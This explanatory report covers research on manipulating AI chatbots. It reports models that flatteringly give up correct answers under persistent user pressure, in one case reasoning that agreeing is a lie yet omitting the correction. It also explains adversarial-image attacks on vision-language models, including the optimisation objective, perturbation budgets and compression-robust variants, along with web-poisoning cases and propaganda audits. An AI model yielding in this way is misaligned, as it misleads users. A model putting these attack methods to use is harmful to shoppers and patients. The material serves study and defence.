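The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not state the correct position in its first answer. Removing those questions lowers the 25-turn rates by less than one percentage point. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, and a human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 86% of sampled turns about false assumptions.

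Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 5, so a different choice of models can't fully explain the gap. Adaptive pressure explains part of it. When the researchers replaced the adaptive user with a fixed script, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate by turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the rest, since popular misconceptions are harder to look up in one step than the basic facts in the other study.

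Length matters too. GPT-5.6 Terra had held out on 75 questions at turn 5 and on 35 at turn 25. If the chance of collapse was the same at each of those 20 turns, it was

1 − (35/75)^(1/20) ≈ 3.7%.

Between turns 1 and 5, the same calculation gives 6.5% per turn. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues likewise found that 84% of the endorsements that remained at the end began right after the first push, and inferred that a model that withstands the first challenge usually withstands the rest of the conversation. That holds for short conversations, but even a 3.7% chance per turn adds up over 20 more turns.

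Persistent users have no less of an advantage when they start a new conversation for each attempt. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, wiped DeepSeek-Chat's memory after every attempt and tried up to eight arguments for each of 50 false answers. The model accepted between 90% and 96% of the false answers at least once. A success rate of one in three per attempt would produce the higher figure, because 1 − (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.96. Cai argues that a model's earlier refusals normally help it keep refusing, but the study didn't test a model that remembers them.

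Cai also tried to separate persuasion from compliance. A judge labelled 79% to 85% of the successful replies as persuasion because the model stated the falsehood as fact, without a phrase such as "as requested". This is weak evidence, since DeepSeek-Chat both wrote and answered the attacks, and the judge was also a language model. The method would help even less with Ghostwriter, which instructs the model to conceal what it is doing.

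Another way to test for a real change is to ask the original question again without the persuasive arguments, as *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) did with GPT-4o-mini. This check is useful while the earlier conversation remains in the context. In a new conversation, it would detect only random variation, because talking to a model doesn't change its parameters.

During a conversation, a model can become much less accurate on the topic discussed while staying accurate on others. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B answered 77.8% of questions about chakras (energy centres in some spiritual traditions) correctly at first, and none after a conversation about them. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. A parent who tested a chatbot with ordinary questions could therefore find it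 reliable even if the conversation had distorted its answers about a vaccine.

### Authority, approval and the difficulty of checking

Yang and colleagues explain Ghostwriter by authority bias, a tendency to trust text that looks authoritative. Research on small open models gives this some support. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) attached wrong hints to medical questions and varied the supposed expertise of the person giving the hint. Three models followed the hints more often as the expertise rose. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), several authorities in agreement misled all five models more than a single authority did. But moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end, which doesn't change how authoritative the source is, also raised the error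 rate by up to 9.9 percentage points.

Other results conflict with these findings. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) concludes that a user's claimed expertise makes no difference, and that "I believe" sways models more than "they believe". In the scripted conversations of Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% for repetition plus a fallacious argument, such as an appeal to authority.

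These findings may be compatible, because a user's boast about having a medical degree is different from a hint from a named specialist. None of these experiments tested invented statistics. Ghostwriter did, but its rewritten claims were also longer and more detailed than the originals. A fairer test of authority bias would compare them with equally long text that contains no statistics or authorities.

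Training on human approval is a more natural explanation for why models give way when users push back. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which answer is better. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* cites a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that such judgements tend to favour answers that match the user's views. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models yield more to a rebuttal when a user makes it in conversation than when they judge the competing arguments neutrally. A casual but confident rebuttal sometimes persuaded models more than a carefully reasoned one.

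*SPINE* also examined the reasoning that some models write before they answer. When models collapsed on false assumptions, the correct fact still appeared in that reasoning 83% of the time for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 50% for Claude. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to make a correction, but its answer left the correction out. Tang, Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that models yield to please the user. The reasoning shows that the fact was available, but it doesn't establish a motive. The fact may still have appeared there because it had already been stated several times in the conversation.

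Emotional appeals preceded a weaker answer in 44.3% of the turns where the simulated user tried them, compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement. This difference may not support the approval explanation, because the simulated user chose its tactic at each turn and may have turned to emotion when the model's answers were already weakening. In the scripted study, which assigned the tactics in advance, emotional wording was slightly less effective than repetition.

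Approval explains the Ghostwriter attack less well, because the parent expresses no opinion for the model to agree with. The model may, however, mistake the planted claim for the parent's own.

Some failures that look like flattery happen because the user's claim is hard to check. In one of the logic puzzles, for example, the user might falsely insist that the Dane owns the dog. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a program to calculate the fewest clues needed to refute such a claim. Models gave in 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough and 48.0% of the time when 12 or 16 were needed.

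For each model, the researchers split the harder puzzles into those it could reliably solve and those it couldn't, based on its first answers in other conversations. Models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the harder puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer.

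More reasoning doesn't help a model recognize an invented survey as it would help with a puzzle that contains all the clues, because nothing in the text shows whether anyone carried out the survey. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reason before they answer, and both scored above 9.4 under Ghostwriter. A chatbot with web search could look up the institute named in the survey, but the campaigner may have made the institute's website too.

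## Can an altered image change a model's answer?

An altered photograph may mislead a chatbot without containing anything false that a person can see, whereas an invented survey reaches it as text, where a suspicious reader could in principle find the false sentence. For example, a shopper may see a cheap watch while the chatbot processes something closer to a Rolex and gives a recommendation that would be reasonable for the more expensive watch. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this on leading commercial models in 2026, but gave no success rate for product recommendations.

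### From pixels to an embedding

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers (for red, green and blue) that usually run from 0 to 255. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, processes them in three stages, as Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) explain in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*:

1. An image encoder turns the pixels into an embedding, much as a retriever's encoder does with a passage of text.
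2. A projection module converts the embedding into the form that the language model uses for text.
3. The language model processes the result together with the user's question and writes an answer.

The language model gets only the encoder's output. If an attacker can make a photograph of one watch produce nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a second watch, the model will answer as though it had received the second photograph.

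A tiny change to the pixels can do this because there are so many of them. Let s be the similarity between the photograph's embedding and the target's, and gᵢ the rate at which s rises with pixel value i. Small changes δᵢ then raise s by about Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every value by ε in whichever direction helps, for a total gain of

ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|.

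An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. An attacker can change each value slightly so that the effects on the model's output add up, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the values matter equally, the deliberate changes have about √150,528 ≈ 388 times the typical effect of random ones. This is why a model can work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail on an equally faint deliberate pattern.

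### Using public encoders against a closed model

An outsider can't calculate these rates for ChatGPT or Claude, whose parameters are secret. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), a team at ETH Zurich, use several public encoders instead. These belong to the CLIP family, which places images and their captions close together in one space of embeddings. If E is the set of public encoders f, the attacker looks for the image x that maximises

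Σ cos(f(x), f(target)), summed over all f in E,

subject to ‖x − x_source‖∞ ≤ ε.

The constraint keeps every pixel value within ε of its value in the original photograph. Zhang and colleagues mostly set ε to 8/255, or 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. The search takes 15,000 small steps, each in the direction that raises the similarity, and resets any value that has moved too far to the nearest allowed one. Random changes to the image along the way make the result less dependent on exact pixel positions. Because CLIP also embeds text, the target can be a phrase or a picture.

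The method works on closed models to the extent that their encoders represent images the way the public ones do. A pattern that fools several encoders probably doesn't depend on a quirk of any one of them. When the researchers started from random noise and targeted a sentence about Elon Musk smoking, the resulting image showed a figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. This suggests that the patterns contain recognisable features of the target that other models can also detect.

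Zhang and colleagues concede that their changes to images aren't fully invisible, especially at high resolution. When they limited the changes to 4/255, almost none of their attempts to make a model name a chosen person succeeded.

Altered images transfer less reliably to other models when the attacker uses only one public encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer is less effective on commercial models, so its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 combine several encoders with varied inputs.

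### Four settings, with uneven evidence

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick, along with some image generators. The newest of the six came out in April 2026, and later versions may respond differently. The success rates of 22% to 100% in the abstract cover only two of the paper's four settings: identity manipulation and evasion of content filters.

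| Setting | Measured trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 altered photographs, 5 questions about each, 6 models | 37.5% to 100% |
| Misidentifying people | 90 altered photographs, 4 models | 22% to 54% named the intended person |
| Evading content filters | 100 altered explicit photographs, 3 image generators; two further tests of 100 images on one generator each | 70% to 100%; 81% and 86% |
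| Product recommendations | Individual demonstrations only | No rate |

In the second setting, the models failed in 84% to 96% of cases to recognise the person shown. They named the person the attacker had chosen far less often. Zini and colleagues found a similar gap on four small open models, using the models' own encoders. Their attacks spoiled a description at least 93% of the time, but steered it to a randomly chosen target only 2% to 47% of the time. A seller may therefore find it easier to stop a model from recognising a rival's camera than to make the model mistake the seller's own camera for a Nikon.

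### Photographs of real events

For the misinformation test, the researchers altered photographs of eight well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The target was the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic, and used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each answer called the event fake.

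| Model | Called the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 40 of 40 |
| Grok 4.2 | 39 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 of 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27 of 40 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 40 |

The evidence rests on eight images rather than 40 independent trials per model, and the results include no rate for the unaltered photographs.

A model that calls an image "fake" may also be describing the file, which really was doctored. When several models were shown an original photograph beside its altered version and asked which one had adversarial changes, they picked the right one, citing visible noise. ChatGPT's answer about the moon landing said that the image "appears altered", which is true of the file, although the landing was real. Some of the attack's successes may therefore come from models noticing the noise. Altering the same photographs just as strongly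 towards a neutral phrase would show how many.

The medical examples avoid this problem, because there is no reason for noise to make a model call a drug safe. The researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, called it safe in pregnancy in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. Grok made the opposite error with an altered picture of Tylenol, warning that this common painkiller could severely harm a baby. Grok also recommended eating a death cap mushroom after the researchers altered its picture to resemble an oyster mushroom. Each of these examples involves a single picture.

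The drug packages also needed a much larger change, 32/255, because models can read the name on the box. Text limited the attack on screenshots of news articles too. Altering only the photograph failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but not when the question was about what the article said. A picture of a vaccine box with a clear label should therefore be harder to exploit than a picture of a mushroom.

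### Watches, shoes and shop pages

In the first product test, every model recommended a $440 Casio G-Shock over a $50 watch. After the researchers altered the cheaper watch's photograph to resemble a Rolex Submariner, every model recommended that watch instead.

The researchers also tried to sabotage a competitor. All six models preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung until the Apple Watch's photograph was altered to resemble a toy watch made of candy. A change of only 4/255 was enough to reverse the recommendation on most models, according to the paper's text, or on all of them, according to a caption. In another example, a screenshot of Amazon results included a picture of a candy watch altered to resemble an Apple Watch. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in assistant, recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than the others.

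These demonstrations show that the attack can work on commercial models, but not how often. The researchers chose the pairs by hand and didn't report repeated trials with different products or positions. Most of the comparisons gave the models little besides the pictures. A shopping assistant would normally have the brand, price and specifications in text, and a $50 price might make it doubt that a watch in the picture is a Rolex.

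Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, asked the open model Qwen3-VL-8B to choose the product that fitted a request from a web-shop page of five. Altering the photograph of one wrong product made the model pick it on 37 of 60 pages (62%). But the attacker had access to the model's parameters, and the changes, of up to 64/255, were visible. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) examines what text a product's photograph should be altered to resemble. In a search on an open model, general praise for the product category worked better than a description of the particular item. Sellers can thus put a kind of advertising copy into a picture, as they do in the product text.

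### A sound answer about the wrong picture

In the Roaccutane example, the model gets a question about a pill and an image embedding that resembles a harmless supplement's. If the image did show that supplement, calling it safe would be correct. Training a model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the error is already in the embedding when the model starts to answer. Hidden instructions and fabricated studies, by contrast, give a model something that it should have ignored or doubted.

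Zhang and colleagues call this authority laundering. The user receives the attacker's falsehood as a trusted system's own answer and has no reason to suspect that the system was responding to a different picture. The researchers measured the models' answers but did not test whether anyone believed them.

One way to plan an attack is to imagine an attacker who can show one picture to a person and any other picture to the model. The attacker couldn't make a well-informed model say that Elon Musk had died, because no picture would make that an honest answer. But the attacker could post a headline about a billionaire's death, alter the accompanying image so that it resembles Musk to the model, and ask Grok who it is. Grok would answer "Elon Musk", and readers would conclude that Musk had died.

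The "fake news" photographs fit this account less well, because "fake news" is a phrase and not a picture that the model could describe faithfully. A long answer can also expose the mismatch. When asked an open question about the altered Tylenol image, Grok named Roaccutane and explained its dangers. An attacker who controls the question can prevent this by asking for a one-sentence answer.

### One image, many questions

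An attacker who posts a picture online usually can't choose what people will ask about it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, looked for images that produce the same reply whatever the question. For each token it writes, a language model gives different weights, called attention, to the parts of its context. Earlier attacks often failed on new questions because the wording of the question regained its influence. The new method therefore adds a penalty to the usual objective of making the chosen reply likely:

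Σ max(0, r − A_image / (A_text + τ))².

Here A_image and A_text are the average attention to image and text tokens, τ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the sum runs over the reply's tokens and selected parts of the model. With r set to 1.5, the penalty is zero once image tokens get at least 1.5 times as much attention as text tokens. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the chosen reply, with image changes of up to 16/255.

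| Open model | Original question | Reworded question | Unrelated question | Unrelated question, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% | 3.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 98.0% | 89.0% | 64.5% | 29.6% |

The chosen replies were stock phrases, such as a greeting or an apology, not opinions about products or vaccines. A chatbot that answered every question with the same phrase would also soon look broken.

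*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) describes an altered image that stays in the conversation and has no obvious effect until the user raises a particular subject. Schlarmann and Hein search for an alteration that maximises the sum of two log-probabilities, one for a normal answer to the first question and one for the attacker's answer to the later one. During the search, they also vary the length of the conversation between the two questions. A user might ask where a landmark is, plan a holiday, and then ask which stock to buy. The model would then recommend GameStop. Other images promoted a particular Motorola phone, an "Apple iCar" that doesn't exist and an invented political party. Some attacks still worked after more than 25 unrelated turns.

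Neither attack has been shown to work on a commercial chatbot. Wang and colleagues found only weak transfer even from one open model to another. Schlarmann and Hein found that their images also worked on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from the one under attack, but they call attacks on models available only through a company's servers an open challenge. Unlike the ETH Zurich attack, which changes only what the picture appears to show, these methods dictate the model's words, which depend on the whole model. A company that builds its chatbot on an open model is exposed to both kinds of attack.

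### Compression and resizing

Websites often shrink and compress uploaded pictures, which can blur or erase an attacker's faint pattern. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) showed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* how an attacker can prepare for such changes. If T is a set of likely transformations and S(x) measures the attack's success on image x, the attacker maximises the average of S(t(x)) over transformations t drawn from T, instead of S(x) alone.

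Preparing an altered image for compression makes a large difference to whether the attack still works afterwards. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an attack that alters product photographs by at most 8/255 to change which product an AI agent selects. Lin, Guo and colleagues report that it succeeded 93.3% of the time on Qwen3-VL, and that JPEG compression at quality 75 cut this to 21.6%. When the attacker accounted for compression while searching for the alteration, the rate recovered to 53.3%. In their own web-shop test, they prepared the images for compression, rescaling, noise and blur. The attack worked on 37 of the 60 pages, and on 31 after they halved each photograph's size, compressed it and enlarged it again.

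JPEG compression and cropping weakened the attention attack too, but did not stop it. On InternVL-2.5, the attack's success rate on unrelated questions for one stock reply fell from 99.6% to 62.0% after compression and to 74.0% after cropping.

The evidence for commercial models consists only of examples. Zhang and colleagues report that their altered images still work after common kinds of degradation, but they give no success rates before and after compression. They also report that a screenshot of an altered image can mislead a reverse image search. Google's image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump, so a chatbot that checks a suspicious picture by searching for it could find results that support its wrong answer.

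## Has this happened to chatbots the public uses?

Yes, although the clearest cases are demonstrations by people who disclosed what they had done. A journalist, a marketer and a medical researcher each invented something, wrote about it online and later found it in chatbots' answers. Links to fake shops and Russian state media also appear in chatbots' ordinary answers. These links show that unreliable pages reach the model, but rarely that anyone wrote those pages for a chatbot to read.

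### A hot-dog champion and an imaginary deodorant

In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never happened. Within 24 hours, he recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the ranking as fact. He also wrote a page about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them as they spoke, the AI Overview listed a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, one of the officers Germain had made up.

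Neither page had much competition. Nobody else had ranked journalists by their appetite for hot dogs, so the subject was a data void. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article that put herself first, but the chatbot she was trying to influence kept naming Germain. Germain thinks his claim had more support by then because a few blogs and the BBC had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. If he is right, exposing a falsehood can make chatbots more likely to repeat it by adding pages that mention it, but one failed attempt is weak evidence for this.

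Gizmodo later found that both companies' systems had stopped repeating the claim. Google's now answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. When prodded, the AI Overview also described a misinformation case about a fictional champion, so press coverage had probably helped to fill the gap in information that Germain had exploited. This wouldn't help someone who asks about a subject no journalist has covered.

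Deana Burke, a marketer, tried the same thing with a product. She invented a deodorant brand called Morrowen and gave it a cheap web address, a three-page website and an article on the newsletter platform Substack. After three weeks, according to *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*, ChatGPT with web search named Morrowen first in all four answers to questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium, once ahead of a real brand backed by clinical studies. It didn't name the brand in answers to 13 broader queries, such as requests for "the best" deodorant, or when web search was off. Claude and Gemini never named it. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) states that "other LLMs" recommended it too, but this is a one-paragraph summary, less detailed than the other account.

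ChatGPT did not mention the brand when web search was off, which suggests that it got the brand from a retrieved page and not from training. The difference between narrow and general questions fits the laboratory results on competition, since far fewer pages discuss irritation from two particular ingredients than discuss the best deodorant. A seller could get around this limit by writing a separate page for each of a hundred narrow questions.

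Marketing firms have run similar tests. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) spread three made-up stories about an invented maker of luxury paperweights. Almost every AI tool he tested used some of the false information, and he concludes that AI tools repeat the most detailed story over others, even when it is false. His employer, Ahrefs, sells marketing software, so it benefits if companies feel they must publish more about themselves.

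But a team with nothing to sell got a similar result on a medical question. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and linked it to computer screens. ChatGPT might then mention bixonimania to a user who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. A patient is much less likely to spot this than a false hot-dog champion, because many real conditions have odd names.

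None of these demonstrations gives a reliable success rate, because recommendations vary even without interference. In a test by the marketing agency Fractl, about half of the suggested brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice, according to ConsumerAffairs.

Real companies are also trying to influence chatbots. The most direct evidence is Microsoft's count of firms that plant notes in chatbots' memories, since those prompts can only be meant for chatbots. Germain also found health information that came from a fake study a company had put online. He cites research on questions that ask for the best product of some kind, in which ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first in roughly 44% of cases. But companies wrote self-serving rankings for search engines long before chatbots existed, so many of these posts may have reached ChatGPT without any special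 effort.

### Fake shops in shopping answers

In September 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. The questions included where to buy the brand, whether it ships abroad and what regional websites it has. Each chatbot gave 2,265 answers, three per question for every brand. The Verge published the results first, in November. A risky website appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

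Podqi classed 718 of the 4,437 web domains it checked as risky. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) reports that this category included sites that imitate a real shop or sell counterfeits, old brand addresses that someone else has registered, and dead pages that anyone could buy and reuse. According to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026), 351 of the risky domains were suspected fakes and 367 were dead. A dead link only wastes a shopper's time unless a criminal has since bought the address.

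The 15% also includes answers that warned the shopper. Across the three chatbots, 9% of answers showed a risky site. Of those, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% gave a warning, as Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports. So about

0.09 × 0.57 ≈ 5%

of all answers recommended a risky site, and some of those sites were dead. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of the answers in which it showed such a site, and Perplexity in 2%. The warnings weren't always useful. ChatGPT told a shopper that copies of Birkenstock sandals are common on cut-price marketplaces, then cited a dead domain with Birkenstock's name in it as a source.

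Questions about regional websites had the highest rate of risky answers, with a risky site in 16% of them. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* adds that this happened for about forty brands that have no local shops. These questions assume that a regional site exists. If a brand has never opened a French shop, no genuine page matches the request, but a fake shop with the brand's name and "france" in its address matches very well. Criminals can find this kind of data void just by checking where a brand doesn't trade. Well-known brands, which have more genuine pages, had about half the rate of risky answers.

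Podqi has a commercial interest in the subject, because it monitors the web for infringements of its clients' trademarks and has them taken down, according to Built In's *Podqi*. One client, the streetwear label Hellstar, used it to remove over 100 fake websites, according to Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion*. Madhappy, one of the brands in the chatbot test, is also a client. Podqi chose the brands, and some were streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so the rates for an average shopping question are probably lower. It also classified the websites with different AI models in its two rounds of testing.

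Perplexity also came last in an earlier test, but ChatGPT and Gemini ranked in the opposite order. In July 2026, a firm called Searchable published the results of more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. Infobae reports that Perplexity pointed to a dead link, a copy or the wrong business in 10% of cases, Gemini in 5% and ChatGPT in 4%.

A fake shop can appear in a chatbot's answer even if its owner wasn't trying to influence chatbots. Criminals built such shops to catch people using ordinary search engines, and a chatbot that searches the web will retrieve some of the same pages. Better evidence of intent would be text on the pages addressed to language models, or fake shops that appear much more often in chatbots' answers than in ordinary search results for the same questions.

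The cloned shops that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found in June 2026 raise the same problem. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT linked to copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The copies took orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details. Retrieval is a simpler explanation for the links than poisoned training data, though poisoning is possible and Futurism relays a suggestion that it happened. Retrieval also fits better with OpenAI's statement that it had removed the sites from its search index. Removing them would have made little difference if the addresses had been stored in the model's parameters.

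### The Pravda network

Russia's government has a clearer motive for influencing chatbots, and since at least 2025 researchers have suspected it of trying to. They have looked mainly at the Pravda network, a collection of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project on Russian disinformation, says the French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024.

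The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimates that the Pravda network publishes more than three million articles a year, aimed at countries from Niger to Japan. In February 2025 the group described a threat it called LLM grooming, which means publishing false narratives in bulk to get them into chatbots' answers. It suspected the Pravda network of doing this mainly because the network's websites were so unpleasant for people to use that they seemed to be made for software.

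That inference is weak. A program that copies articles onto cheap websites costs very little to run, and whoever runs it may not care about the layout, or could be trying to influence ordinary search engines. But the suspicion seemed to gain support in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. By that November, an article from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), discussed whether Russia was really grooming chatbots or this was a moral panic.

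The largest test since then appeared on November 17, 2026. It comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a research organisation that NATO accredits but doesn't run. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. They counted how often an answer cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences:

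| Language of the answer | Cited a hostile-state source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

These are large differences for answers about one election. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations. Most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that publish under their own names. If each Russian-language answer that cited hostile-state sources did so once, and the network's share was the same in every language, the network appeared in about 0.35% of Russian-language answers.

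The answers were also generally factual. A chatbot might correctly give the date of the election or the name of a candidate, citing a Russian state news agency. But the answers rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated.

### Audits that seem to contradict each other

Other audits published in the same few months give very different impressions. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes an experiment in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, then put them to chatbots and search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, and they repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse, but NPR reports that they also challenged the falsehoods most of the time.

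The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) less than two months later. GDI commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its 128 answers about them, and Mistral did so in 71%.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which GDI says didn't happen. Mistral answered yes and cited Russia's defence ministry, with no caveat. Claude quoted the ministry's claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. Both answers count as repeating the claim, though they would leave readers with very different impressions.

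GDI also recorded how the models repeated the claims. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. As a share of all their answers, this is

0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34% for Mistral and 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20% for Claude.

So two models that look the same by one measure differ considerably by another. Mistral also contradicted itself when asked the Volnoye question eight times, sometimes presenting the capture as fact and once finding no evidence for it. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, and a different set of claims could give noticeably different percentages.

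Like the NATO centre, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted citations. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. Questions worded in Russia's favour and questions about Ukraine's military conscription were more likely to produce such citations. NewsGuard instead measures how often chatbots fail to debunk false claims. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed on pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which counts as a failure even though the user learns nothing false.

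| Audit | Questions about | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | One election, in three languages | Citing a hostile-state source | 4.0% to 34.6%, depending on language |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine, some with a pro-Russian slant | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | Almost one-fifth |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
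| NPR and NewsGuard | False narratives from three governments | Pushing back against the claim | Most answers |
| Lin and Blachez | Pro-China false claims | Failing to debunk the claim, including refusals | 53% and 24% |

These results can all be correct, because an answer can cite Russian state media to rebut it or repeat a Russian claim without citing anyone. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so counting only links would have missed some of the sources behind its answers.

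The choice of claims probably explains most of the difference between GDI's and NPR's results. A false narrative that NewsGuard has already identified has probably been rebutted somewhere online, and a chatbot with web search can find the rebuttal. GDI deliberately chose claims that almost nobody except Kremlin-aligned sources had written about. Its result is a fair estimate of how two models handle the hardest questions, but it is a poor guide to their answers to an ordinary question about the war.

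Refusals can distort comparisons over time as well. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate at which chatbots spread false claims had doubled in a year. The figures in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* are 18% in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. But in 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions, and in 2025 they answered all of them. Among the questions they did answer, the share of false replies rose from

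18 / (100 − 31) ≈ 26%

to 35%. That is still worse, but it is far from double. Part of the remaining rise may come from the questions that chatbots used to refuse, which could be harder than the rest.

Language matters in other audits too. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president, the chatbot answered that more than a third of the population had, citing the Mandarin edition of the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Evidence for smaller languages can be very limited. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) found references to Russian-funded channels or sites with Kremlin narratives in answers from four of five chatbots, but it asked each chatbot only four questions. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) also concerns citations, which don't by themselves show whether an answer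 endorsed the outlet's claims.

### Grooming, data voids or the language of the question

Researchers have offered two main explanations for Russian material in chatbots' answers. One is grooming, in which someone mass-produces pages for chatbots to find. The other is data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources haven't covered. If grooming is the main cause, it makes sense to track down the networks responsible, but if data voids are, publishing reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help more.

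The two can operate together, as when someone sees that a subject has no coverage and deliberately fills the gap. Germain did this with hot dogs. But the two predict different things about which sources chatbots cite, on which subjects and when.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences in the Latvian study came mainly from how the assistants retrieve sources, not from coordinated interference. Covert networks such as Pravda supplied hardly any of the material, though they should have supplied much of it if grooming were the main cause. A campaign aimed at the election should also have produced more hostile-state citations as voting approached, but the researchers found no such rise.

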